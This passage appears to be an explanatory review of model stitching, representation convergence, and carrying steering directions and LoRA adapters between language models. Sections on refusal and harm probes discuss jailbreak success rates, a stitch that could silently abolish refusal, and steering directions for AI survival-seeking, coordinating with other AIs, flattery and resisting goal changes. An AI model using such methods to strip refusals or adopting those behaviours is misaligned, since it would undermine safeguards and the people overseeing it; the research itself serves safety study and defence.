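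In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) stitched networks to themselves and found much stronger evidence of hacking. A layer should match itself better than it matches any other layer in the same network. Task loss matching passed this test for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a small vision transformer, while direct matching passed it every time. They also trained detectors to recognise activations that a layer would not normally produce. With task loss matching, the detectors could often completely separate stitched activations from normal ones, even for some layers stitched to themselves, where leaving the activations unchanged would have been a perfect match.

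High accuracy after task loss matching is weak evidence that two models work alike. Low accuracy is better evidence that they differ, because the map between them was trained to do well on the task.

Direct matching is safer but can be too strict. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, an image model trained without text, to SigLIP2, which learned from images and text together. Even when the converted activations were very close to the expected ones at the join, the final activations could be quite different, probably because the target's later layers amplified small errors. They therefore trained the map to match the target's final activations. With the models joined at layer 2, this gave 51.4% accuracy on satellite images, compared with 49.4% for direct matching and 25.1% for task loss matching.

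*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, matching the target's activations at every layer from the join to the second-to-last. Mai and colleagues also inserted the same trainable map into each model alone, to measure how much an extra layer helps by itself. The stitched models did better than these controls.

### Two sizes of language model

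Chen and colleagues stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used direct matching and trained two affine maps together, one up from the small model and one down from the large one. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same token, the training minimised:

‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + ‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

The last two terms encourage the maps to undo each other. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on web pages and measured how well the stitched models predicted the next token. Lower losses are better, and the percentages compare each stitched model with its target.

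| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

Loss is a logarithm, so these percentages make the damage look smaller than it is. Perplexity, e raised to the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses from. Stitching the 2B Gemma model into the 9B one raised the target's perplexity from about 11 to 27. In the other direction, it rose from about 12 to 15.

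Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits how well the stitched model performs. That fits GPT-2 small, which did almost equally well alone and when stitched into GPT-2 medium. It doesn't fully explain the Gemma result, because the 2B model did much worse stitched into the 9B model than it did alone. The map, or the way the two models use their activations, must account for the rest of the drop.

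Converting activations from the small model to the large one and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of similarity, because the test used none of the large model's layers and the training had directly optimised for this result.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

An affine map can also carry tools for analysing a model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation x into features and then rebuilds it:

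features = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

reconstruction = features · W₂ + b₂

σ sets most features to zero, and each row of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. In one Pythia autoencoder, for example, one feature responds to geometry and another to nouns after "the".

To use a small model's autoencoder on a large model, Chen and colleagues convert the large model's activations to the small model's activation space, apply the autoencoder, and convert the reconstruction back. Because both conversions are affine, the researchers can fold them into the autoencoder's weights, which gives a new autoencoder for the large model without further training.

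The transferred autoencoders were usable but much less accurate than the originals. The original Gemma autoencoder left 21% of the variance in the 2B model's activations unexplained, while the transferred one left 42% unexplained in the 9B model. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. One reason is that a transferred autoencoder can only cover as many dimensions as the small model has. Still, training that started from the transferred autoencoder reached high accuracy in Pythia-160M with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

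### German moves and Greek does not

The same maps can transfer a single behaviour. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues took the difference between a Gemma model's average activations on that language and on English. They used this direction to make the model answer 163 English prompts in that language, then used the map to transfer the direction to the other Gemma model. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended language for seven of the languages.

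| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues divide the transferred direction's success rate by that of the target's own direction and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Most languages score close to 0 or 1, but the calculation exaggerates the split. French counts as a full success in the 9B model mainly because that model's own French direction barely worked, as also happened with Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Romanian also counts as a full success because the transferred direction produced it in about 1% of replies and the model's own direction in none. Latvian counts as a failed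 transfer, although the 9B model's own direction failed too.

The Greek and Czech results are better evidence that transfer failed, because the 9B model's own directions for those languages worked. These failures are also hard to explain by connectivity. Replying in Greek presumably involves about as many parts of the model as replying in German, and both transfers were between the same two models, yet the transferred direction succeeded 4% of the time for Greek and 83% for German.

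A more likely cause is the text used to fit the map. Languages that were common in a sample of web text transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on the same kind of text, which is mostly English, so errors in Greek would have added little to the total error that training minimised. Refitting the map on equal amounts of each language would test this explanation.

Transferred directions worked less well for steering the chat versions of the same models to follow instructions about reply format. They sometimes matched the target's own directions but never beat them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the formatting tokens in chat prompts were the cause, because the map's training text did not contain them. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so the original directions were probably noisy.

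### Which features survive the map

Chen and colleagues also compared structural and semantic features from the sparse autoencoders. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the grammar. They classed features that were active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and the rest as semantic. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to predicting the next token matched between the original and the larger model.

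Structural features generally transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. This may be because larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, which the smaller model has no directions for.

A few features with known functions in GPT-2 small kept those functions in GPT-2 medium. Two entropy features, a type that other researchers have linked to how confident a model is in its predictions, kept their characteristic properties. Another feature still increased one attention head's focus on the first token, but in GPT-2 medium it also reduced a different head's focus on that token.

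If structural features have more connections within a model than topic-specific features do, the result is evidence against the complexity hypothesis, because structural features moved more reliably. But Chen and colleagues did not count connections. They also point out that structural features tend to be active more often, which could explain why the map preserves them better.

### Across families and architectures

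All of Chen and colleagues' pairs shared a family and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps between models from different developers. They sent the last activations of Qwen2.5-7B through the output head of Llama-3-8B, the part that turns activations into next-token probabilities. This combination answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the reverse combination answered 58. Qwen and Llama alone also scored 70 and 58, which is unsurprising because the model supplying the activations had already done almost all the computation.

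Joining the two models a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave 0%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that independently trained models share the form of their output but not their internal reasoning. The experiment may not support this, because they describe decoding the mapped activations through the target's output head and do not mention running its remaining layers. If those layers did not run, even a perfect map would fail.

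The tokenizer also mattered. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position.

Stitching in the middle can work even between different architectures, at least under favourable conditions. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined versions of Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent model. Both have 32 layers, the same width and the same tokenizer, and were initially trained on the same collection of text. The paper used a single nonlinear map, trained without task answers, for every layer. The table gives the percentage of school science questions answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%.

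| Layers run in the first model | Pythia, then RWKV | RWKV, then Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| 9 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| 25 | 59.6 | 47.0 |

Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%, so some of the combinations lost little. They did much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 11 for RWKV alone and 16 for Pythia alone, but it rose to 45 when 5 layers of Pythia ran before RWKV and to 94 in the reverse order.

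Here too, part of the apparent difference between architectures arose because the map was used on text unlike its training data. Kotama and colleagues had trained the map on instructions and answers. When they replaced it with a simpler affine map fitted on Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 45 to 22.

The divergence between the two models, measured as the share of variance that the map leaves unexplained, was 41–44%. But passing each model's activations through the map and back into the same model left about 30% unexplained, so the difference between the models added only 10–15 percentage points. The divergence also did not predict how well a stitch would work. With RWKV first, the divergence hardly changed with the depth of the join, while the score on the science questions fell from 59.6% to 47.0%.

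### Whether models are converging

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, regardless of their architecture, their training data, or whether they process images or text. According to the complexity hypothesis, well-connected behaviours suffer most in transfer when models differ, so if capable models do converge, connectivity should matter less for transfer between them.

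*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. Much of that evidence consists of similarity scores. One of the most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It runs from 0, for no shared linear structure, to 1, for arrangements that differ only by rotation and overall scale.

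*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For purely random activations of width d, compared on n inputs, the standard CKA score is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.5 at a width of 1,000. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

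To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs they paired and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. When they compared vision models with language models, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from global measures such as CKA. The models still matched in which inputs they placed nearest to each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

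Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layer pair can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between the local and global measures is hard to interpret because they also differ in what they compare.

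Other results suggest that shared architecture and training data explain much of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters less alike, lowering their CKA score from 0.864 to 0.612. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. The score for untrained models may partly reflect the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues described.

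*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of four models, but true synonyms clustered together in only one. This pattern is more consistent with models learning which words appear together in similar training data than with models sharing a deeper understanding of meaning.

However, these similarity scores are a poor guide to whether two models can work together. Bansal and colleagues found that CKA could be as low as 0 between networks that stitched together well and differed only in their random starting point. In Kotama and colleagues' experiment, CKA between corresponding layers averaged 0.05. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that CKA identified only 5.5% of a set of effective joins between a small and a large image model.

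Agreement about near neighbours may not be enough to move behaviours either, because steering directions often come from comparing two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and these sets can be far apart.

### One behaviour in a whole layer

A stitch converts everything in a layer at once, and it is usually scored by its average loss over all kinds of text. Stitching is therefore better for measuring how much two models differ overall than how well one behaviour transfers. A stitch could abolish refusal with almost no effect on the score. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a refusal and the stitch raised the loss on those tokens from 2 to 12, the average loss would rise by only 0.001, while the smallest increase in Chen and colleagues' experiments was 0.21.

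Testing the stitched model only on harmful requests would solve that problem, but if both models can refuse, a refusal from the stitched model does not show which one supplied the behaviour. Similarly, Pythia and RWKV can each answer science questions alone, so Kotama and colleagues' results show that the two models can work together, but not that an ability moved from one to the other.

A better test would use behaviours that only the source model has, such as fixed replies to invented code words, and measure how many of the source's layers the target needs to produce them. Researchers could then compare behaviours with different connectivity using the same pair of models and the same map. Chen and colleagues came close by moving 20 language directions through one map, but those behaviours probably differ little in connectivity, and both models could already write in many of the languages.

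## Carrying a steering direction from one model to another

A stitch moves a whole layer at once, whereas a steering direction can isolate one behaviour.

### How a direction gets across

The direction usually starts as a difference between averages. The experimenter runs two sets of prompts through the source, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activations at one layer:

v = average activation on the first set − average activation on the second set

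Both models then process a shared set of inputs, and the experimenter fits an alignment map to the paired activations. If each column of X_S and X_T holds the source's and target's activations for one input, the two most common maps are:

ridge map: the W that minimises ‖W X_S − X_T‖² + λ‖W‖²

Procrustes map: the R that minimises ‖R X_S − X_T‖², where RᵀR = I

A ridge map can rotate, stretch and squash the space. The λ term penalizes large entries, so the map fits less of the noise. The condition on R allows only rotation and reflection.

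Ridge maps often include a constant b, so that Wx + b predicts the target's activation. A direction is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y)

The experimenter can therefore map the direction with W alone. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, add the constant anyway, which shifts every mapped direction by the same amount, whatever the behaviour.

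The last step is to choose the size of the push, because activations differ enormously in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the numbers in an activation had an average variance of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. That makes Gemma's spread more than 600 times as wide, so a push sized for Llama would have almost no effect there. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, shrink the carried direction to length 1 and multiply it by σ, a measure of how widely the target's own activations spread:

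h ← h + aσd, where d = Wv / ‖Wv‖

If σ is 2.4 and the strength a is −1, every activation moves 2.4 units against the direction, which should make the behaviour less likely.

### What a flexible map can hide

An invented source model with two numbers per activation shows why the choice of map matters. The first number is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is +1 for long requests and −1 for short ones. Activations average (1, 0) on the harmful requests and (−1, 0) on the harmless ones, so the harm direction, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0).

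Suppose the target model stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Copying (2, 0) unchanged would push along the target's length axis and make requests look shorter. Both maps recover the rotation from the four kinds of request and turn (2, 0) into (0, 2), which is the target's harm direction.

Suppose a second target has the same layout but stretches the harm axis and shrinks the length axis almost to zero, so that a long harmful request sits at (−0.1, 5). Suppose also that the experimenter starts with a bad source direction, (1, 1), halfway between harm and length. The ridge map (with λ close to zero) turns it into (−0.1, 5), about 1 degree from the target's harm direction. The Procrustes map turns it into (−1, 1), which is still 45 degrees off.

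The flexible map has repaired a bad direction using information from the target, which is the danger that Bosco and Srinivasan warned of. The algebra shows how it happens. A direction carried by a ridge map always equals

Wv = X_T c, where c = (X_Sᵀ X_S + λI)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ v

This is a weighted sum of the target's own activations on the fitting inputs, and the source only sets the weights c. If the inputs are harmful and harmless requests, any weights that roughly separate the two groups will produce a direction close to the target's own harm direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their ridge map could turn even random source directions into directions with a cosine of up to 0.515 to the target's refusal direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

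A Procrustes map cannot stretch one axis more than another, so success with it is much better evidence than success with a more flexible map that the two models arrange the information in the same way. It is not proof, because some rotation will turn any given direction into any other, and a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted matrix. The evidence is strong if the rotation also works on kinds of input it was not fitted to. The other safeguard is to fit a flexible map only on inputs unrelated to the behaviour, which give it little chance to learn the distinction from the target model.

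### Refusal in four kinds of architecture

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether a harm probe rotated from one model into another works on unseen kinds of harm. The probe is a linear classifier that scores how harmful a request looks from a model's activations. They trained it in the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then rotated it into the state-space model Falcon-Mamba-7B. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with similar-sounding harmless ones in eight categories. The researchers left out one category at a time when fitting the probe and the rotation, and tested on that category.

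The measure was again the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The carried probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the carried probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. This comparison is more informative than the average because both probes were close to perfect on the other categories. Across categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for both source models. Without the discrimination category, the correlation was 0.85 for the probe from Llama and 0.99 for the one from Mistral.

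As a control, the rotation was fitted to mismatched inputs, pairing the source model's activations on one prompt with the target's on another. The carried probe's AUC fell to 0.33, compared with 1.00 for a correctly fitted rotation on the same test. The 0.75 above came from a harder test, so it is not the right comparison. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranked harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones, which can happen when a wrong rotation reverses the probe's direction.

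The control shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't show how much the models share. If the mismatched pairs combined harmful prompts with harmless ones, they removed the distinction the probe depends on, so the probe would fail even if the models shared nothing else. A stricter test would shuffle prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group.

The results support a shared representation up to a rotation and a rescaling of each axis, which is a weaker claim than rotation alone. Bosco and Srinivasan had to standardise the activations before rotating them, rescaling each number to the same spread. Without this step, the carried refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.68 (from Llama) or 0.35 (from Mistral) to Falcon-Mamba's own, compared with 0.998 after it. Rescaling each axis separately is a form of stretching. In the second invented target above, standardising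 the activations, rotating them and converting back to the original units gives exactly the same answer as the flexible map.

The probe from Llama also reached an AUC of 1.00 in the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for shuffled controls. Causal tests indicate that transferred refusal directions also influence refusals in the new architectures, although the evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where random directions had a sizeable effect too.

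To defend a model, the experimenter strengthens refusal instead. In Falcon-Mamba, adding a direction carried from Llama reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, from 97.0% to 28.5%. Falcon-Mamba's own direction reduced it from 98.0% to 5.0%. The carried direction had roughly three quarters of the effect of Falcon-Mamba's own, though the two were applied at partly different layers. RWKV-6 was harder to protect even with its own direction, which cut jailbreak success only from 47.5% to 27.5%.

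This defence has little practical value by itself. It adds the refusal direction only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful, and at that point a program could print a fixed refusal instead. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two methods in Falcon-Mamba, using the same detector. Both stopped every jailbreak in that test. On harmless requests that look suspicious, the refusal rate was 46.3% with steering, 47.5% with the fixed reply and 32.5% with no defence.

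A carried direction is more useful for detecting harmful prompts when labelled examples from the target model are scarce. With 64 labelled prompts and a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, a direction carried from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts of an unseen kind in Falcon-Mamba. A direction calculated in Falcon-Mamba from the same 64 prompts caught 62.8%. When the test prompts resembled the labelled ones, both methods were nearly perfect, so the carried direction had no advantage.

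This gain came from a ridge map, so it shows that carrying a direction can be useful but doesn't show that the models share a representation. The source direction also came from a much larger set of labelled examples, so the two methods did not start with equal information, though this is realistic if the developer already has a well-studied model.

Where researchers calculate a direction can matter more than where they add it. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction calculated from a layer's own output, before that output joins the residual stream, worked equally well when added to the output or to the stream. A direction calculated from the stream itself mostly produced broken text at the same strength. A transfer may therefore fail because researchers calculated the direction at a poor point, so a failure doesn't show that the behaviour can't be moved.

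### Fewer unsafe tool calls in larger models

Bonás and colleagues used the second safeguard, fitting their maps only on harmless requests. They studied models that can call software tools, and counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a call that would advance a harmful request, such as filtering job applicants by the income of their neighbourhood. They carried directions from smaller to larger models in three families, and models in the same family differ much less than a transformer and a state-space model do.

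To find a direction, they sampled four responses to each request from the smaller model and recorded the fraction z that were unsafe. Each request's activation then counted according to how far its fraction was from the average:

v = average of (z − average z) × activation

They did this separately in five languages and added the results. To translate the direction, they ran 1,024 harmless tool-use requests through both models, reduced each model's activations to 256 main directions, and used ridge regression to fit a map between the two sets. Subtracting the translated direction lowered the rate of unsafe calls in two of the three larger models.

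| Target | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change in points | 95% interval | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.65 | −12.63 to −1.94 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.15 | −46.53 to −23.22 | 0.60 |

The changes count only pairs of responses with valid labels both before and after steering, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the rates. Accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks fell by 0.77 points in the Ministral model and did not change in the Llama model. In the third family, the larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, made no relevant calls in the tests used to choose a steering strength, so the experiment could not test whether the transferred direction reduces them.

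The map error on new harmless requests measures how far two models diverge. The Llama models were further apart by this measure, yet the carried direction removed about 73% of unsafe calls there and only 41% in the Ministral model. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the push was stronger in the Llama model. The direction was also added at the second-to-last of the 70B model's 80 layers. A push that late may mostly make the words that begin a tool call less likely, which would depend on little of the model's internal processing.

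The estimated size of the Llama effect depends heavily on which model judges the calls. Bonás and colleagues used one language model as the main judge and checked its labels with two others, Claude and Grok. The labels from Claude and Grok differed on 58.93% of 952 possible violations by the 70B model, and the estimated reduction ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points across judges. Every estimate is a reduction, but without human labels it is unclear which is closest to the truth.

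Carried directions were not uniformly better than directions calculated in the larger model itself. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points, which suggests that the carried ones had a specific effect. However, in a further test that reversed the push in the 70B model, a direction calculated from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the carried one. Part of the effect in that model may therefore be a change in its general readiness to call tools.

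The method still needs access to the target model, even though the map is fitted without harmful requests. The researchers used the target's responses to such requests to choose the layer and steering strength. Without those responses, the result might be weaker.

### Three concepts through the same maps

Behaviours are easier to compare when they all go through the same maps. Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", a model's tendency to say it does not know an answer. They fitted ridge maps in both directions between each pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 12,800 neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

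The study tested whether each carried direction could detect a concept in the target model and whether it could steer that model's behaviour. For a fair steering comparison, the strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them disturbed the target's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

A probe needs a different translation from a steering direction. If M is the map from the target back to the source, the source's probe w scores a target activation h as w·(Mh), which equals (Mᵀw)·h, so the correct probe in the target is Mᵀw. The two translations are the same under a rotation but can differ greatly under a ridge map. When the researchers translated Llama's truthfulness probe into Gemma as if it were a steering direction, it kept 10% of its above-chance accuracy instead of 89%.

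The table gives the results for truthfulness. The probe columns show how much of the target probe's above-chance accuracy remained after transfer, and the last column shows how much steering lift was recovered, relative to the lift from the target's own direction.

| Source and target | Probe, ridge map | Probe, Procrustes map | Steering, ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 80% | 64% |
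| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 90% | 53% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 93% | 62% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 90% | 69% |

A rotation transferred the probes about as well as the flexible map did. This is good evidence that the models share a way of representing truthfulness, since the texts used for fitting were unrelated to truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so it is unclear whether it would also match the flexible map at changing behaviour.

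Steering transferred less well than detection. Carried directions had 50–93% of the native effect for sentiment and 30–79% for "unknown", while the probes for "unknown" kept 89–96% of their accuracy. Part of this gap comes from measuring detection by AUC, which changes little when an excellent probe gets somewhat worse. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79% of their strength, and detection still transferred better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The harm probe's success in Falcon-Mamba is therefore only indirect evidence that a direction will control behaviour in that model.

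Sentiment transferred better than truthfulness overall. This would fit the complexity hypothesis if truthfulness depends on more of the model, but nobody has counted the connections of either. The difference may instead arise because the maps were less accurate for truthfulness. The map from Llama to Qwen predicted 33% of the variance in Qwen's activations on the sentiment texts and only 16% on the truthfulness texts. Steering achieved 93% of the native effect for sentiment and 64% for truthfulness.

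However, that explanation doesn't hold when the maps are compared on truthfulness alone. The map from Llama to Gemma fitted the truthfulness texts best, predicting 26% of the variance, but transferred steering worst. Steering transferred best with the map from Gemma to Qwen, which had the poorest fit at 13%.

"Unknown" shows that the effect of a carried direction depends on how confident the target model is in its answers. Steering each model with its own direction made it say "I don't know" 18–44 percentage points more often on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2–5 points more often on questions it had answered wrongly but consistently. Steering therefore mostly changes answers in which the model had little confidence. The three models also agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer.

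The cosine between a carried direction and the target model's own is a poor guide to whether steering will work. Sentiment directions carried into Gemma from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, but produced 70–72% of its effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion directions carried between architectures steered selectively in models that process images and text, even though their cosines with the target's own were only 0.18–0.29. A high cosine can also mislead, since random directions reached 0.515 in the refusal experiments.

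### Maps made from words

An experimenter can fit a map without running any text through the models. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* using unembedding vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. They took the vectors for 100,000 tokens from two models of the same family, fitted a least-squares map from one set to the other, and used it to carry steering directions between the models' middle layers.

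The method works because adding a token's unembedding vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries additions made at earlier layers to the final layer. A steering direction is often close to the unembedding vectors of related words. In Llama 3, the direction for preferring immediate rewards was close to the vectors for "simpler" and "immediate", and the opposite direction was close to those for "wait" and "delay".

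Lee and colleagues carried directions for seven behaviours from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B one:

- coordinating with other AIs
- accepting changes to its goals
- making things up
- preferring immediate rewards
- wanting to survive
- flattering the user
- refusing

In most cases, the carried directions changed the target model's answers in much the same way as its own directions did. Directions carried between GPT-2 models also reduced toxic text about as well as the target's own did in most cases.

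The Llama tests used questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would rather have a million dollars today or a billion in a year. A small push towards certain words could change the model's choice without changing how it behaves in a long conversation. If the map mainly transfers the vocabulary associated with a behaviour, even a highly connected behaviour could pass such a test.

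Whether the approach works may also depend on the model family. Lee and colleagues found that token vectors had similar layouts across most Llama 3 and GPT-2 models but not across Gemma 2 models, and they did not test steering in Gemma. Maps fitted on activations do work in Gemma 2, as the earlier transfers of reply languages between Gemma-2-2B and 9B show.

Bello and colleagues fitted their activation maps between the same two Gemma models on general text and carried directions for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs, replying in French and refusing, among others. The target's preferences under the carried and native directions were highly correlated on a further set of two-choice questions. This measure overstates how well the directions carried over, because if neither direction did anything, the preferences would be identical and the correlation perfect. The small differences they report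 between the scores have the same weakness wherever the native direction had little effect.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation can carry the direction for a single word between language models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They fitted a map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. They also carried the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, into a model that takes images as input, and this made the second model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

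This is stronger evidence for a shared layout than most of the refusal results, because the fitting data did not include the test words. But the 92% is relative to the flexible map rather than the target's own directions, so it does not measure how much the transfer lost overall. Producing one word is also a very narrow behaviour, so the result suggests that rotation is enough for simple outputs but leaves open whether it is enough for behaviours that need several steps.

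### Where carried directions fail

Some failures probably come from the map between models, as with the Greek and Czech directions in the Gemma models. Others occur because the target model barely has the behaviour that the direction is meant to trigger. Bosco and Srinivasan studied Codestral-Mamba-7B, a state-space model for writing code that has had little safety training. A probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but the model rarely refused anything. Strengthening its own refusal direction did not help, because its text became incoherent before it began to refuse. A better translation of a refusal direction from another model would be unlikely to work either.

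A different problem is that two models may represent refusal in the same way but relate it differently to other behaviours. Jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, for example, shift its activations along a second direction, which Bosco and Srinivasan call the persona direction. Its cosine to the refusal direction was +0.65 (an angle of about 49 degrees) in Llama's residual stream, where their rotation into RWKV-6 started, and −0.49 (about 119 degrees) at the point in RWKV-6 where it ended. A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot carry both directions exactly, although standardising the activations could correct some of the mismatch.

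Countering role-play in Falcon-Mamba required two directions at once. Strengthening refusal alone cut jailbreak success from 81.5% to 38.0%, and also suppressing the persona cut it to 17.5%. The same combination did not work in RWKV-6 or Zamba2, and failed differently in each. The researchers calculated both directions afresh in each model, so these failures are evidence about combining the two directions, not about carrying a direction between models. They would fit the complexity hypothesis, but they may only mean that the two directions needed different strengths.

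## Moving LoRA adapters and task vectors

Unlike a steering direction, a weight update could add a skill or fact that the target model lacks, so it is the better test of whether a transfer can add a new behaviour as well as activate an existing one. It is also harder to translate, because its input and output sides each need their own map.

### What a LoRA adapter contains

A weight matrix W in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA trains only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update:

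ΔW = BA, so the layer computes y = Wx + B(Ax)

A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the rank. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies the product.) At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the numbers in W.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the update adds (a · x)b to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input. The more x points along a, the more of b the update adds. A rank-1 adapter is therefore like a steering direction whose strength depends on the input, and a rank-16 adapter is the sum of 16 of these.

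Both a and b are written in the source model's coordinates, which ties the adapter to its base model. If the target's activations are the source's rotated by R, replacing a with Ra corrects the input side, since (Ra) · (Rx) = a · x. Similarly, b needs the rotation for the output side. A task vector from full fine-tuning also has an input side and an output side, but its rank is usually much higher.

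An adapter can fail even on a later version of the same model. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested an adapter for LLaMA3.1-8B on several updated versions of the model. The adapter worked best on the version with the most further training, so the amount of change alone did not determine how well it worked.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by training adapters that take a model's attention patterns as input instead of its activations. These patterns record how much each token attends to the others, so they don't depend on the coordinates a model uses for its activations. They carry information about syntax, which may limit what such an adapter can do.

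### Projecting onto the target's weights

LoRA-X, ProLoRA and Cross-LoRA use only the two models' weights. Moving an adapter with them takes no training data, and nobody has to run any text or images through the models. All three start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms in order of size:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to the input direction vᵢ and adds the output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ.

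Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, designed an adapter that can only change the strengths of the 320 largest terms, so it has 320 trainable numbers per matrix. To move it, they project it onto the target's singular vectors, and they do this only in layers where the two models' vectors overlap enough:

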